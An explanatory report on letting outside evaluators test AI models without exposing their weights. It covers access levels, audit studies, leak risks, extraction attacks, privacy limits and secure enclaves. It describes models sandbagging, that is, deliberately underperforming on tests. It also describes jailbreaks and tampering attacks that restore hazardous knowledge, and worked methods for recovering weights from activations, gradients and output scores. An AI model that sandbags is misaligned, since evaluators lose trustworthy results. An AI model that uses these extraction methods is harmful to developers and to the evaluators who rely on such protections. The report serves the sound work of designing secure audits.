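# Evaluating AI models from outside without exposing their weights: secure computation and secure rooms

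## Why outside evaluators need a model's internals, and what developers need to protect

External evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people outside the company that built it. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research do this work, often in the days before a model's release. They check what harm the model could help someone do and whether its safeguards hold. Some tests need only a chat window, but others need access to the numbers inside the model, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model themselves.

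Several techniques aim to give evaluators access to a model's internals without giving them a copy of the model. Some use hardware that hides data even from the machine's owner. Others use restricted interfaces, methods for computing on encrypted data, or a guarded room that no file can leave. Judging these techniques requires knowing what the evaluator wants to see and what the developer fears losing.

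### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by multiplying and adding. Suppose a very small one decides whether a chatbot answers a request. Two numbers describe the request: x₁ measures how much it looks like ordinary homework, and x₂ how dangerous the topic is. The network computes two intermediate numbers and then a score:

h₁ = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂)

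h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

The chatbot answers if y is above zero and refuses otherwise. The six multipliers (3, −1, 1, 2, 2 and −1) are the weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every request. The intermediate numbers h₁ and h₂ are activations, and they change with each request. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the activations are 1 and 5 and y is −3, so the chatbot refuses.

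A gradient measures how much the output changes when another quantity changes slightly. Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 raises the score from −3 to −2.5, so the gradient with respect to x₁ is 5. Adding the contributions of the two paths from x₁ to y gives the same figure, since the path through h₁ contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and the path through h₂ contributes −1 × 1 = −1. Weights have gradients too. The last weight multiplies h₂, which is 5, so changing that weight by 0.1 changes the score by 0.5. A large language model works on the same principle with billions of weights, and it outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

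Anyone who has the six weights and the three formulas can run this network on any computer, indefinitely. The same holds for a large model, given enough hardware. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can close an abuser's account, repair a fault or withdraw the model. None of these measures affects a copy on someone else's machine, and the holder can duplicate the file freely. The safeguards trained into the model then offer little protection. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, removed them almost entirely using a small number of harmful examples.

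### Degrees of access

An evaluator with black-box access sends inputs and sees outputs. For the small network, the evaluator would learn only that the chatbot refused. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the score of −3. White-box access gives the evaluator all the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to change them. Casper and colleagues add a category that is important for secure evaluation, de facto white-box access, in which the evaluator can run any white-box analysis indirectly but cannot copy the weights.

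The table shows what common tests require, with the refused request above as the example. The last column gives the level at which each test becomes possible under the scheme in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | What it needs | In the small network | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets, hand-written attacks | Outputs | Record "answered" or "refused" | AL1 |
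| Scoring by token probabilities | Probabilities behind the output | Read the score, −3 | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning | Changing weights by further training | Move the last weight to −0.3: the score becomes 0.5 and the chatbot answers | AL2, or AL3 with a training objective of the evaluator's own |
| Probing | Reading activations | Check whether h₂ is high whenever the topic is dangerous | AL3 |
| Steering | Changing activations | Add 2 to h₁: the score becomes 1 | AL3 |
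| Gradient-based search for failures | Gradients | Raise x₁ by 0.7, as the gradient suggests: the score becomes 0.5 | AL3 |

The last row shows a small example of a jailbreak. The request now looks more like homework, and the chatbot answers it. A black-box tester might find the same trick, but only by trying changes one at a time. Token probabilities offer a smaller benefit, letting an evaluator compute how often a model would give an answer, whereas a black-box tester has to ask the same question many times and count.

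Charnock and colleagues' three levels cover access to the model, the information that comes with it and the time allowed. AL1 combines black-box access with basic documents and at least 20 business days. It includes the model's written-out reasoning and versions of the model without safety training. AL2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, the verdicts of the safety filters and a description of the company's own tests. AL3 adds full activations and gradients, the filters themselves, complete internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data, with more than 20 days to work. But in practice, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

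The access labels are inconsistent. Casper and colleagues say that only white-box or de facto white-box access allows fine-tuning, while the newer scheme puts ordinary fine-tuning at AL2. The newer scheme also classes viewing some activations as grey-box, but leaves activations out of its list for AL2. Readers therefore learn little from an evaluator's report of "grey-box access" unless it lists the permitted operations.

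### Does deeper access find more?

Casper and colleagues wrote when, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading proprietary models had worked with only black-box access and limited documents. They argued that one harmful answer proves a model has a fault, but a thousand queries that produce none prove little, because there are far too many possible inputs to test and the evaluator has to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the questions can also patch the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

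The paper uses flattery to illustrate what access to a model's internals adds. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model tells conservative and liberal users what each wants to hear. An auditor who sees only outputs can do no more than collect examples in which this does not happen. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If no classifier can do it, the auditor has better grounds for thinking that the model will not flatter in this way. This inference is only as good as the classifier, and the paper concedes that such methods are imperfect. The paper gives more concrete evidence that internals help in finding attacks. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient search on an open model and then trying the result on the closed one.

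Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provided better evidence a year later in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight methods meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, "unlearn" hazardous biology. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six tampering attacks that changed weights or activations. The original model got 70% of a multiple-choice biology test right. After one of the best unlearning methods it got 26%, close to chance. The best prompt attack raised that to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. For seven of the eight methods, scores after tampering were between 57% and 71%. The eighth method kept the score to 36%, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently. A black-box evaluator would have wrongly concluded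 that several of these models no longer contained the hazardous knowledge.

Something similar holds for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that black-box detection failed, while probes were promising but raised false alarms. Fine-tuning on one correct example restored sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes also improved the scores of models that weren't sandbagging.

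The best counterargument also comes from an experiment. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to carry one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An automated investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to find the behaviour with different tools. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its three best tools were all black-box and reached between 51.6% and 58.0%. Each used a second model to write many varied prompts, such as the opening words of a reply that the target then had to continue. White-box tools helped on the easier models, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but did little or nothing on most others. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

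In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) suggest that earlier results may have overstated the value of white-box tools, because a tool that seems to uncover a model's rule may add nothing if the model will describe that rule when prompted well. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, and varied whether the models explained the rule truthfully, falsely or not at all. Prompting matched or beat every white-box method when the explanations were truthful. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved predictions of the model's decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points, and most other ways of reading the internals gave no reliable benefit. Results also depend on what is hidden. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three white-box tools helped auditors find a planted racial bias, but steering made it harder to find a bias about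 age.

In all of these experiments, researchers planted the behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, and nobody knows whether the results carry over to behaviours that arise on their own. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) states this limitation explicitly. The investigator in AuditBench was also a small model that often failed to use good evidence from its tools, so a stronger model might get more from the same tools. Some of the best-performing "black-box" techniques also need more access than an ordinary chat product gives, because the evaluator must control how the reply begins or the hidden formatting that separates user from assistant.

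Still, the reply narrows the case for deeper access. Che and colleagues found that changing a model's weights was far more effective than prompting at revealing how much the model can be made to do. But when Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether an investigator can discover an unknown behaviour, well-organised prompting did better than reading activations. An evaluator who worries about concealed capabilities therefore has a strong case for fine-tuning access, while the case for access to raw activations depends more on what interpretability research may yet achieve.

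### What the developer stands to lose

By early 2025, training a leading commercial model cost tens of millions of dollars, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025). Two well-known leaks show how quickly a developer can lose control of a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta began sending the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, soon confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

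Neither leak came from an audit. Both happened after the developer gave someone outside a usable copy of the weights, researchers in one case and a customer in the other. The leaks are good evidence against sending weights to evaluators, but only weak evidence against letting evaluators work on weights that the developer keeps.

The fullest public account of the risks comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, with support from Google. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts to define seven categories of risk. Model theft means obtaining a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training process to build something similar. Model manipulation means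 altering the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor. A jailbreak or safety bypass tricks the model without changing it. The other three are accidental exposure, credential compromise (someone steals an evaluator's login) and access persistence (the login still works after the evaluation ends).

The taskforce then rated how far each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that the harm would be much harder to bring about without that access. Five of its rows show the pattern:

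| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | n/a | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | n/a | Medium | High | Medium | n/a |
| Changing internals | Medium | n/a | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | n/a | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | n/a |
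| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

These ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. None of the incidents that the taskforce cites as examples began with an audit. In the matrix, though, the ability to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, carries the highest risk overall and also has the best evidence behind it, which is awkward for evaluators. Much of that risk depends on where the altered model goes. An evaluator who fine-tunes a copy that the developer later deletes cannot plant a backdoor in the product.

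How well a developer must guard the weights depends on who wants them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, describe five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops professionals who attack opportunistically.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 stops routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations.
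- SL5 stops those same organisations when the target is a top priority.

They also advise developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. An evaluator's own server would add another system holding the weights, and probably a less secure one. If a developer at SL4 sent its weights to an evaluator at SL2, the weights would in effect have only SL2 protection.

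Developers also have smaller worries. Supervising visitors takes up staff time, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues respond that AI companies regularly hire researchers from their competitors, so employees may spread more know-how than auditors do.

### The test is a secret too

Evaluators also have information to protect. They usually test a closed model through the developer's application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The developer's servers receive the test questions in readable form. If the developer stores them, they may end up in the training data of the next model, which can then score well because it was trained on the answers. Some questions, such as those on cyberattacks or weapons, are also sensitive in themselves.

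Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. The problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Outside evaluators need access to a model's weights and activations, which the developer needs to protect. Evaluators, in turn, need to keep their test questions secret. The developer has no direct need for the questions, but it does need to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and the simplest way to check is to watch the test, which reveals the questions.

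Some developers promise certain customers "zero data retention", meaning they store nothing the customer sends. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether external evaluators get such terms, or how anyone could verify them. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, avoided relying on such promises by testing OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set that they were prepared to see leak and keeping their fully private set away from the API.

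Secrecy also guards against a developer that prepares for the test. Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise the official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run more cleanly during it. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it generally knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the computer that runs the model. It could submit one version of a model for testing and sell another, and an evaluator with only API access cannot tell.

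Keeping tests secret has drawbacks, because outsiders cannot check the quality of a test they cannot see, and developers often know best how to get the most out of their own models. After METR examined one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can give much of this help as extra access and information, without seeing the test, and that evaluators whose tests stay private could be accredited. Their argument seems right for question sets, which lose their value once exposed, but less convincing for exploratory work on a model's internals, where the evaluator may not know what to ask for until one of the developer's engineers explains what is there.

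An evaluation in which the evaluator cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the test is called double-blind. Being double-blind is not enough, because both secrets could be safe while the developer runs the wrong model, or while the test is too shallow to find anything. A method of secure evaluation therefore has five requirements to meet:

1. The weights stay secret. The evaluator, and anyone who breaks into the evaluator's systems, cannot obtain a usable copy.
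2. The test stays secret. The developer cannot read the questions or the scoring method, or keep them for training.
3. The right model ran. The evaluator has evidence, beyond the developer's word, that the results came from the model the developer named, and ideally from the one its customers use.
4. The analysis is deep enough. The method supports the operations that the question calls for, which may mean token probabilities, activations, gradients or fine-tuning.
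5. What leaves is limited. Scores, transcripts and activations all carry some information about the weights, and in sufficient quantity they can help an outsider to reconstruct parts of the model, so someone has to control what the evaluator takes away.

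## How much of a model can leak through the results

A model uses its weights to compute everything an evaluator sees. One test score reveals almost nothing about them, but enough activations can reveal whole layers.

### Counting the bytes

A simple safeguard is to cap egress, the amount of data that leaves the protected environment. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each fills 1,000 gigabytes (GB), so if at most 1 GB can leave each day, stealing a full copy takes about 1,000 days. The cap works whatever method the thief uses because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, nobody can steal more than 10 GB if only 10 GB leaves the data centre. This matters when evaluators run their own analysis programs next to the weights, because a malicious program could hide weights in the digits of the scores it reports. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight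 Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic already limits egress.

The cap has to cover all accounts and digital channels together, and it doesn't stop a visitor from memorising or photographing information. The developer also has to base it on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model, which may be much smaller than the stored file. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model's weights to about 1.15 bits each with little loss of accuracy after some retraining. At that rate, a trillion weights fit into 144 GB, and copying them out would take 144 days instead of 1,000.

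An evaluator who only reads answers can work under a much tighter cap. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 10 megabytes (MB) a day is enough for about 2.5 million tokens of transcripts. At that rate, even the compressed copy would take 39 years to leak.

Activations are much bulkier. A model with 100 layers, each passing on 8,192 two-byte numbers, produces about 1.6 MB of activations per token. The activations for a million tokens fill 1.6 TB, more than the weights. Under the 10 MB cap, an evaluator could take away the activations for six tokens a day. Raising the cap far enough for serious research on activations would also leave room for a full copy of the weights.

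The size of the results is also a poor guide to how much they reveal about the model. A terabyte of activations from similar prompts may be so repetitive that it reveals few of the weights, while a much smaller but more varied set can be enough to work out a layer's weights exactly.

### Solving for a layer

The small network in the previous section began by multiplying two inputs by four weights. Leaving aside the max(0, …) step, its first layer has the form y = Wx, where W is a table of weights with two rows and two columns:

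y₁ = ax₁ + bx₂

y₂ = cx₁ + dx₂

An outsider who doesn't know a, b, c and d can work out the whole layer from two examples. The input (1, 2) gives the output (1, 5), and the input (1, 1) gives (2, 3). The first outputs give two equations, a + 2b = 1 and a + b = 2, so b = −1 and a = 3. The second outputs give c + 2d = 5 and c + d = 3, so d = 2 and c = 1.

In general, recovering a layer's W takes as many input-output pairs as W has columns, and the inputs must be independent, meaning that none can be made by scaling and adding the others. The input (2, 4) would have been useless as a second example because it is twice (1, 2), so its output is twice (1, 5).

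The same method works on a chain of 100 layers with 8,192 rows and columns each, if the outsider sees the input and output of every layer. Such a chain has 6.7 billion weights. In principle, 8,192 tokens are enough to solve for all of them, and the activations for those tokens take up 13.4 GB, the same as the weights at 16 bits each. Solving for the weights is therefore no faster than copying them, and the byte cap still limits the theft. But the activations look like ordinary research data, even to a human reviewer, and exporting them under a cap of 1 GB a day would take two weeks.

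Real networks are harder to solve. With the max(0, …) step back in place, the input (1, 4) makes the first neuron compute −1 and pass on 0. The outsider then learns only that a + 4b is not above zero, which narrows down the weights much less than an equation would. Rounding makes every equation slightly wrong, and the errors grow when the inputs are nearly alike. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, also has several matrices in each layer, so recording one set of numbers per layer misses the steps in between. Its attention step also mixes information from different tokens. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only some of the sub-networks, and the activations contain no information about the rest.

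*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves how far the simple argument extends. For networks of plain layers with a smooth, reversible function in place of max(0, …), an observer who sees every activation needs slightly more inputs than the width of the widest layer to determine the weights in almost all cases. If the observer sees only final outputs, the guarantee requires about twice as many inputs as the network has weights. For a network with a trillion weights and a widest layer of 8,192 numbers, that means two trillion inputs with final outputs alone, compared with 8,193 with every activation. The result for final outputs also shows only that the data determine a single function, and gives no practical way to calculate it. With max(0, …), no finite number of inputs determines every network exactly, though enough random inputs determine it approximately.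 The paper also covers stacks of attention layers, but without the other parts of a transformer.

Gradients can reveal weights even faster. In the small network, the input (1, 4) switches off the first neuron, which leaves y = −(x₁ + 2x₂). The gradients with respect to the two inputs are then −1 and −2, which are the second neuron's weights, 1 and 2, multiplied by the last weight, −1. One query therefore reveals both weights, up to a common factor. Researchers showed in 2019 that anyone who can obtain gradients from a two-layer network of this type can build an almost identical copy, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recounts.

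### What output scores reveal

A language model's last layer turns a list of hidden numbers into one score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a tiny model has two hidden numbers, u and v, and three tokens with the scores u, v and u + v. The third score is the sum of the first two for every prompt, so anyone who collects a few outputs can conclude that there are only two hidden numbers. A large model might have 100,000 tokens and 4,096 hidden numbers. After 4,096 independent outputs, every further output is a weighted sum of earlier ones, which reveals that the model's hidden width is 4,096.

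The same outputs reveal the last layer up to a transformation. The outsider sees the scores s = Wh but neither the weights W nor the hidden numbers h. For any invertible matrix G,

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

so the layer WG gives the same scores as W if the hidden numbers change to match. Doubling every weight and halving every hidden number, for example, leaves the scores as they were. The outsider therefore recovers WG without knowing G.

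Commercial APIs did not return all the scores, but some showed the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features to work out the rest. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
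|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The last layer holds only a small share of a model's weights, about 2% in a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layer before it, and no immediate practical harm from the last layer leaking.

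OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major provider that still gave customers token probabilities, and only for a handful of models. The attack is now largely unavailable to ordinary customers, but an evaluator who receives probabilities for the whole vocabulary has the information that made it work.

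Finlayson and colleagues also estimated the cost of narrowing G down to a rotation. The queries alone would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights. With their method, the calculation for the larger model would then take thousands of years.

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proved that an outsider can recover the weights of a single attention head, one of the units inside a transformer that determine which earlier tokens matter. With several heads, different weights can produce exactly the same outputs, so *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) recovered a standard form of the weights that behaves identically. It also extended the method to a simple one-layer transformer.

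The most advanced result for a single layer came in December 2026, when Zheng, Chen and Dong reconstructed a complete transformer block (one layer with all its parts) from its outputs alone, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. The largest block had just over a million weights. On new inputs, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 0.8%, even when the original used coarsely rounded numbers. But the researchers had built the blocks themselves, knew the design and could feed in any list of numbers.

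No public API gives a customer that much control, because customers send text and the reply has passed through every layer. An evaluator's tools might come closer. Steering one layer while probing the next would give much the same access as Zheng and colleagues had, though to layers hundreds or thousands of times larger. The attack also extracts a lot of data. It needed between a quarter and half a query per weight, and each query returned 256 numbers, so it extracted roughly 70 to 120 numbers for every weight recovered. A cap on output bytes would stop it long before it had copied a large model.

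The leak from output scores can also help an evaluator. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) showed that the pattern in a model's scores works like a signature. If the scores change but the pattern stays the same, the developer has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the pattern changes too, the last layer is different. In a later paper, they suggest giving the details of the last layer to a trusted third party, who could then check whether a given output came from that model. If a developer hides all scores to protect the weights, the evaluator loses this evidence that the right model ran.

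### Copying behaviour without the weights

Distillation trains a second model on the original model's answers, copying its behavior without recovering any of its weights. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) treats distillation separately from attempts to recover weights or architecture. Brown and colleagues note that the imitation usually performs much worse than the original.

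A model's answers can still be valuable to someone trying to copy its abilities. *DistillGuard* (2026) cites Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, small open models that gained substantial abilities by training on the answers of commercial models. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models, and Hurel and colleagues classify the case as suspected model theft.

*DistillGuard* tested defences against distillation that change or restrict a model's answers and found them generally insufficient. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that such defences also fail when the process includes reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Copiers are also hard to identify, because their queries look like anyone else's. A byte cap protects less against distillation than against theft of the weights, because a useful set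 of answers can be far smaller than the weights file.

An evaluator who sees only what paying customers see adds little to the risk that someone will use the model's outputs to imitate it. The risk grows if the evaluator also sees what the public product hides, such as the model's full written reasoning or complete token probabilities, because these can help an imitator more per answer than the text alone.

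### What the limits cost an evaluator

The strictest option is to release only totals. An evaluator who learns that a model got 412 of 1,000 questions right has received one of 1,001 possible results, or just under 10 bits of information. A thousand such scores carry at most 10,000 bits, about 1.25 kilobytes. This limit follows from counting the possible results, so it holds however the evaluator picks the questions. It restricts what leaks about the weights, but totals can still reveal whether the model got a particular question right. The evaluator can find this out by subtracting the total for 999 questions from the total for the same 999 plus one more. Because the evaluator can't read the answers, they also can't tell a refusal from a mistake or catch an error in the grading.

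*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a compromise in which the most capable model sends a limited number of bits to a weaker model, which then writes the text. The counting proof still applies, but an evaluator would read the weaker model's prose, which is poor evidence of how persuasive or deceptive the stronger model can be.

Rounding reduces the number of bytes, but the idea that it prevents reconstruction is only a rule of thumb. Zheng and colleagues' result counts against it, because their attack worked on a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding can also remove what the evaluator is looking for. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer becomes zero when probabilities are rounded to two decimal places.

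Even when the probabilities were hidden, Carlini and colleagues could work out the scores by adjusting them and watching which token came out on top. This took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when the probabilities were visible. Removing the customer's ability to adjust scores would work better, but the 2024 paper by Finlayson and colleagues argues for this on the grounds that nobody knows a way round it, without proving that none exists. Removing it would also take away a tool users have for blocking unwanted tokens and controlling what the model writes.

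Adding random noise makes each answer less exact, but averaging repeated answers reduces the noise. If someone asks the same question 100 times and receives fresh noise each time, the typical error of the average is a tenth of that of a single answer. The developer can return the same noisy answer to every repeat, but a slightly reworded question may still receive fresh noise. Noise also makes small differences between models harder to detect, and without a formal guarantee, the developer has to guess how much to add.

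Differential privacy provides such a guarantee. Computer scientists developed it for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one person. A randomised procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, changing one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. In an evaluation, a record could be one test question. Replacing a question changes the number of correct answers by at most one, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough to satisfy the inequality. For ε = 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average, or one percentage point in a test of 1,000 questions. The guarantee weakens with each release because the values of ε add up. After 100 such releases the total is 10, which allows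 the probability of a result to rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the guarantee no longer offers real protection.

Differential privacy, as described so far, protects the evaluator's questions. To protect the weights, D and D′ must be two versions of the model. If they differ in a single weight, the guarantee covers only that weight, while a thief wants all of them. If they differ in k weights, the factor grows to e^(kε), which soon becomes too large for the guarantee to be useful. If D and D′ can be any two models, the guarantee covers all the weights, but then a safe model and a dangerous one must fail the test with nearly the same probability. Differential privacy therefore protects tests better than it protects weights, because protecting all the weights would leave the evaluator with almost no information about the model.

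A query budget limits how many questions an evaluator can ask. For a complete transformer, any particular budget is a rule of thumb, but for a simple layer a proof supports it, because with fewer independent examples than columns, infinitely many matrices fit the data. That proof assumes that the weights could be any numbers. Suppose the outsider in the earlier example had seen only that (1, 2) gives (1, 5), but knew that every weight was a whole number from −3 to 3. Of the 2,401 possible layers, 12 would remain. Real models often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and Carlini and colleagues note that this limited precision could in principle help an attacker, though the calculation may be too hard in practice.

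On a public API, one person can open many accounts, so a query budget works only if the developer tracks everyone's queries together. This is much easier with a few named evaluators. The budget also makes testing less thorough, since searches for rare failures can take thousands of attempts.

Developers can also restrict adaptive queries, which depend on earlier answers. Suppose a secret number lies between one and a million, and evaluators can only ask whether it is above a given value. Someone who chooses each question after hearing the last answer can find the number in 20 questions, but someone who must submit every question in advance needs 999,999 to be sure of finding it. Requiring a fixed list therefore defeats some attacks, but there is no general proof that it protects a language model's weights. The counting bound is a firmer safeguard because 20 yes-or-no answers carry at most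 20 bits, whether or not the questions are adaptive.

A fixed list of queries suits a standard question set but rules out exploratory work. An evaluator searching for jailbreaks makes small changes to the same prompt, each guided by the last result, and a monitoring system may flag this as attempted extraction. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often evade systems that look for suspicious patterns, so stricter monitoring could obstruct honest evaluators more than thieves. Developers can avoid some of this conflict by letting the search run freely inside the protected environment and limiting only what leaves it, as the proposed restricted interfaces do.

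## How secure enclaves keep data hidden while it is processed

Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. But a processor needs the weights in readable form to run the model, and at that point whoever controls the machine can usually copy them from its memory. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the computer's owner cannot read its memory. Confidential computing is the use of enclaves to protect data during processing.

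Enclaves for AI usually protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs alongside others on the same hardware. A program called the hypervisor manages the virtual machines and can normally read everything inside them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, features built into the companies' server processors, prevent the hypervisor from doing this. Intel's older SGX protects a single program instead of a virtual machine.

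### One job from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a cloud company's computer, and a user wants to send the model questions. The developer doesn't want the cloud company to see the weights, and the user doesn't want either company to see the questions.

The protection starts in the factory, where the maker burns a secret key into each chip. Anyone with the matching public key can easily check signatures that depend on the secret key, but forging them is practically impossible. The maker also signs a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced this arrangement in NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic for AI models. A chain of five certificates connects the key that signs the H100's reports to a root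 certificate that NVIDIA controls.

When the cloud company starts the virtual machine, the processor creates a new key for that machine's memory. Circuits in the processor encrypt whatever the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypt it when the machine reads it. The hypervisor never has the key, so if it copies the memory, it gets only encrypted data.

The system also records which software it is loading. It computes a hash of each layer, a short value that works like a fingerprint, and combines the hashes into a running total:

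r₁ = H(r₀ ‖ H(firmware))

r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ H(operating system))

r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ H(model-serving program))

Here H is the hash function, r₀ is a fixed starting value and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Changing one character in any layer changes r₃, and nobody knows a practical way to find different software that gives the same r₃. Engineers call such values measurements.

Before trusting the machine, the developer and the user need evidence of what is running on it. Attestation provides this evidence in a report that contains the measurements and is signed by the chip. The party checking the machine first sends a new random number, which the hardware includes in the report. If an attacker replays an old report from an uncompromised machine, it will contain the wrong number.

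A genuine report doesn't prove that the user is talking to the machine it describes. An attacker in the middle could forward the report but substitute their own encryption key, then read everything the user sends. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system for Intel TDX and the H100 that prevents this. The enclave creates a pair of keys when it starts and keeps the private key inside. The signed report includes a hash, H(random number ‖ public key). The user's software computes the same hash from the key it received and ends the session if the two values differ.

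The checker also compares the measurements with expected values. An H100 report has room for 64 measurements, and NVIDIA publishes reference values for each version of its firmware and driver. The checker then asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates. The checker's rules determine how strict the check is. The prototype in *OpenPcc*, for example, accepts processors with the status "OutOfDate", which means they lack current security updates. A full check took about two seconds, and the user's software could rely on the result for five minutes before repeating it.

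If the report passes, the developer can release the key that decrypts the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how this could work. The encrypted weights can be kept in ordinary cloud storage, while a separate key service holds the decryption key. The enclave sends the service its report, which includes a new public key. After checking the report, the service uses that public key to encrypt the decryption key so that only this enclave can open it.

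The enclave can now decrypt the weights and load the model. The user encrypts a question with a key shared only with the enclave, and the enclave decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer. In *OpenPcc*, the enclave also wipes the question and the model's working data before sending the answer. When the job ends, the H100 deletes its session keys and erases its memory before the rest of the computer can access that memory again.

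### Who controls the key to the weights

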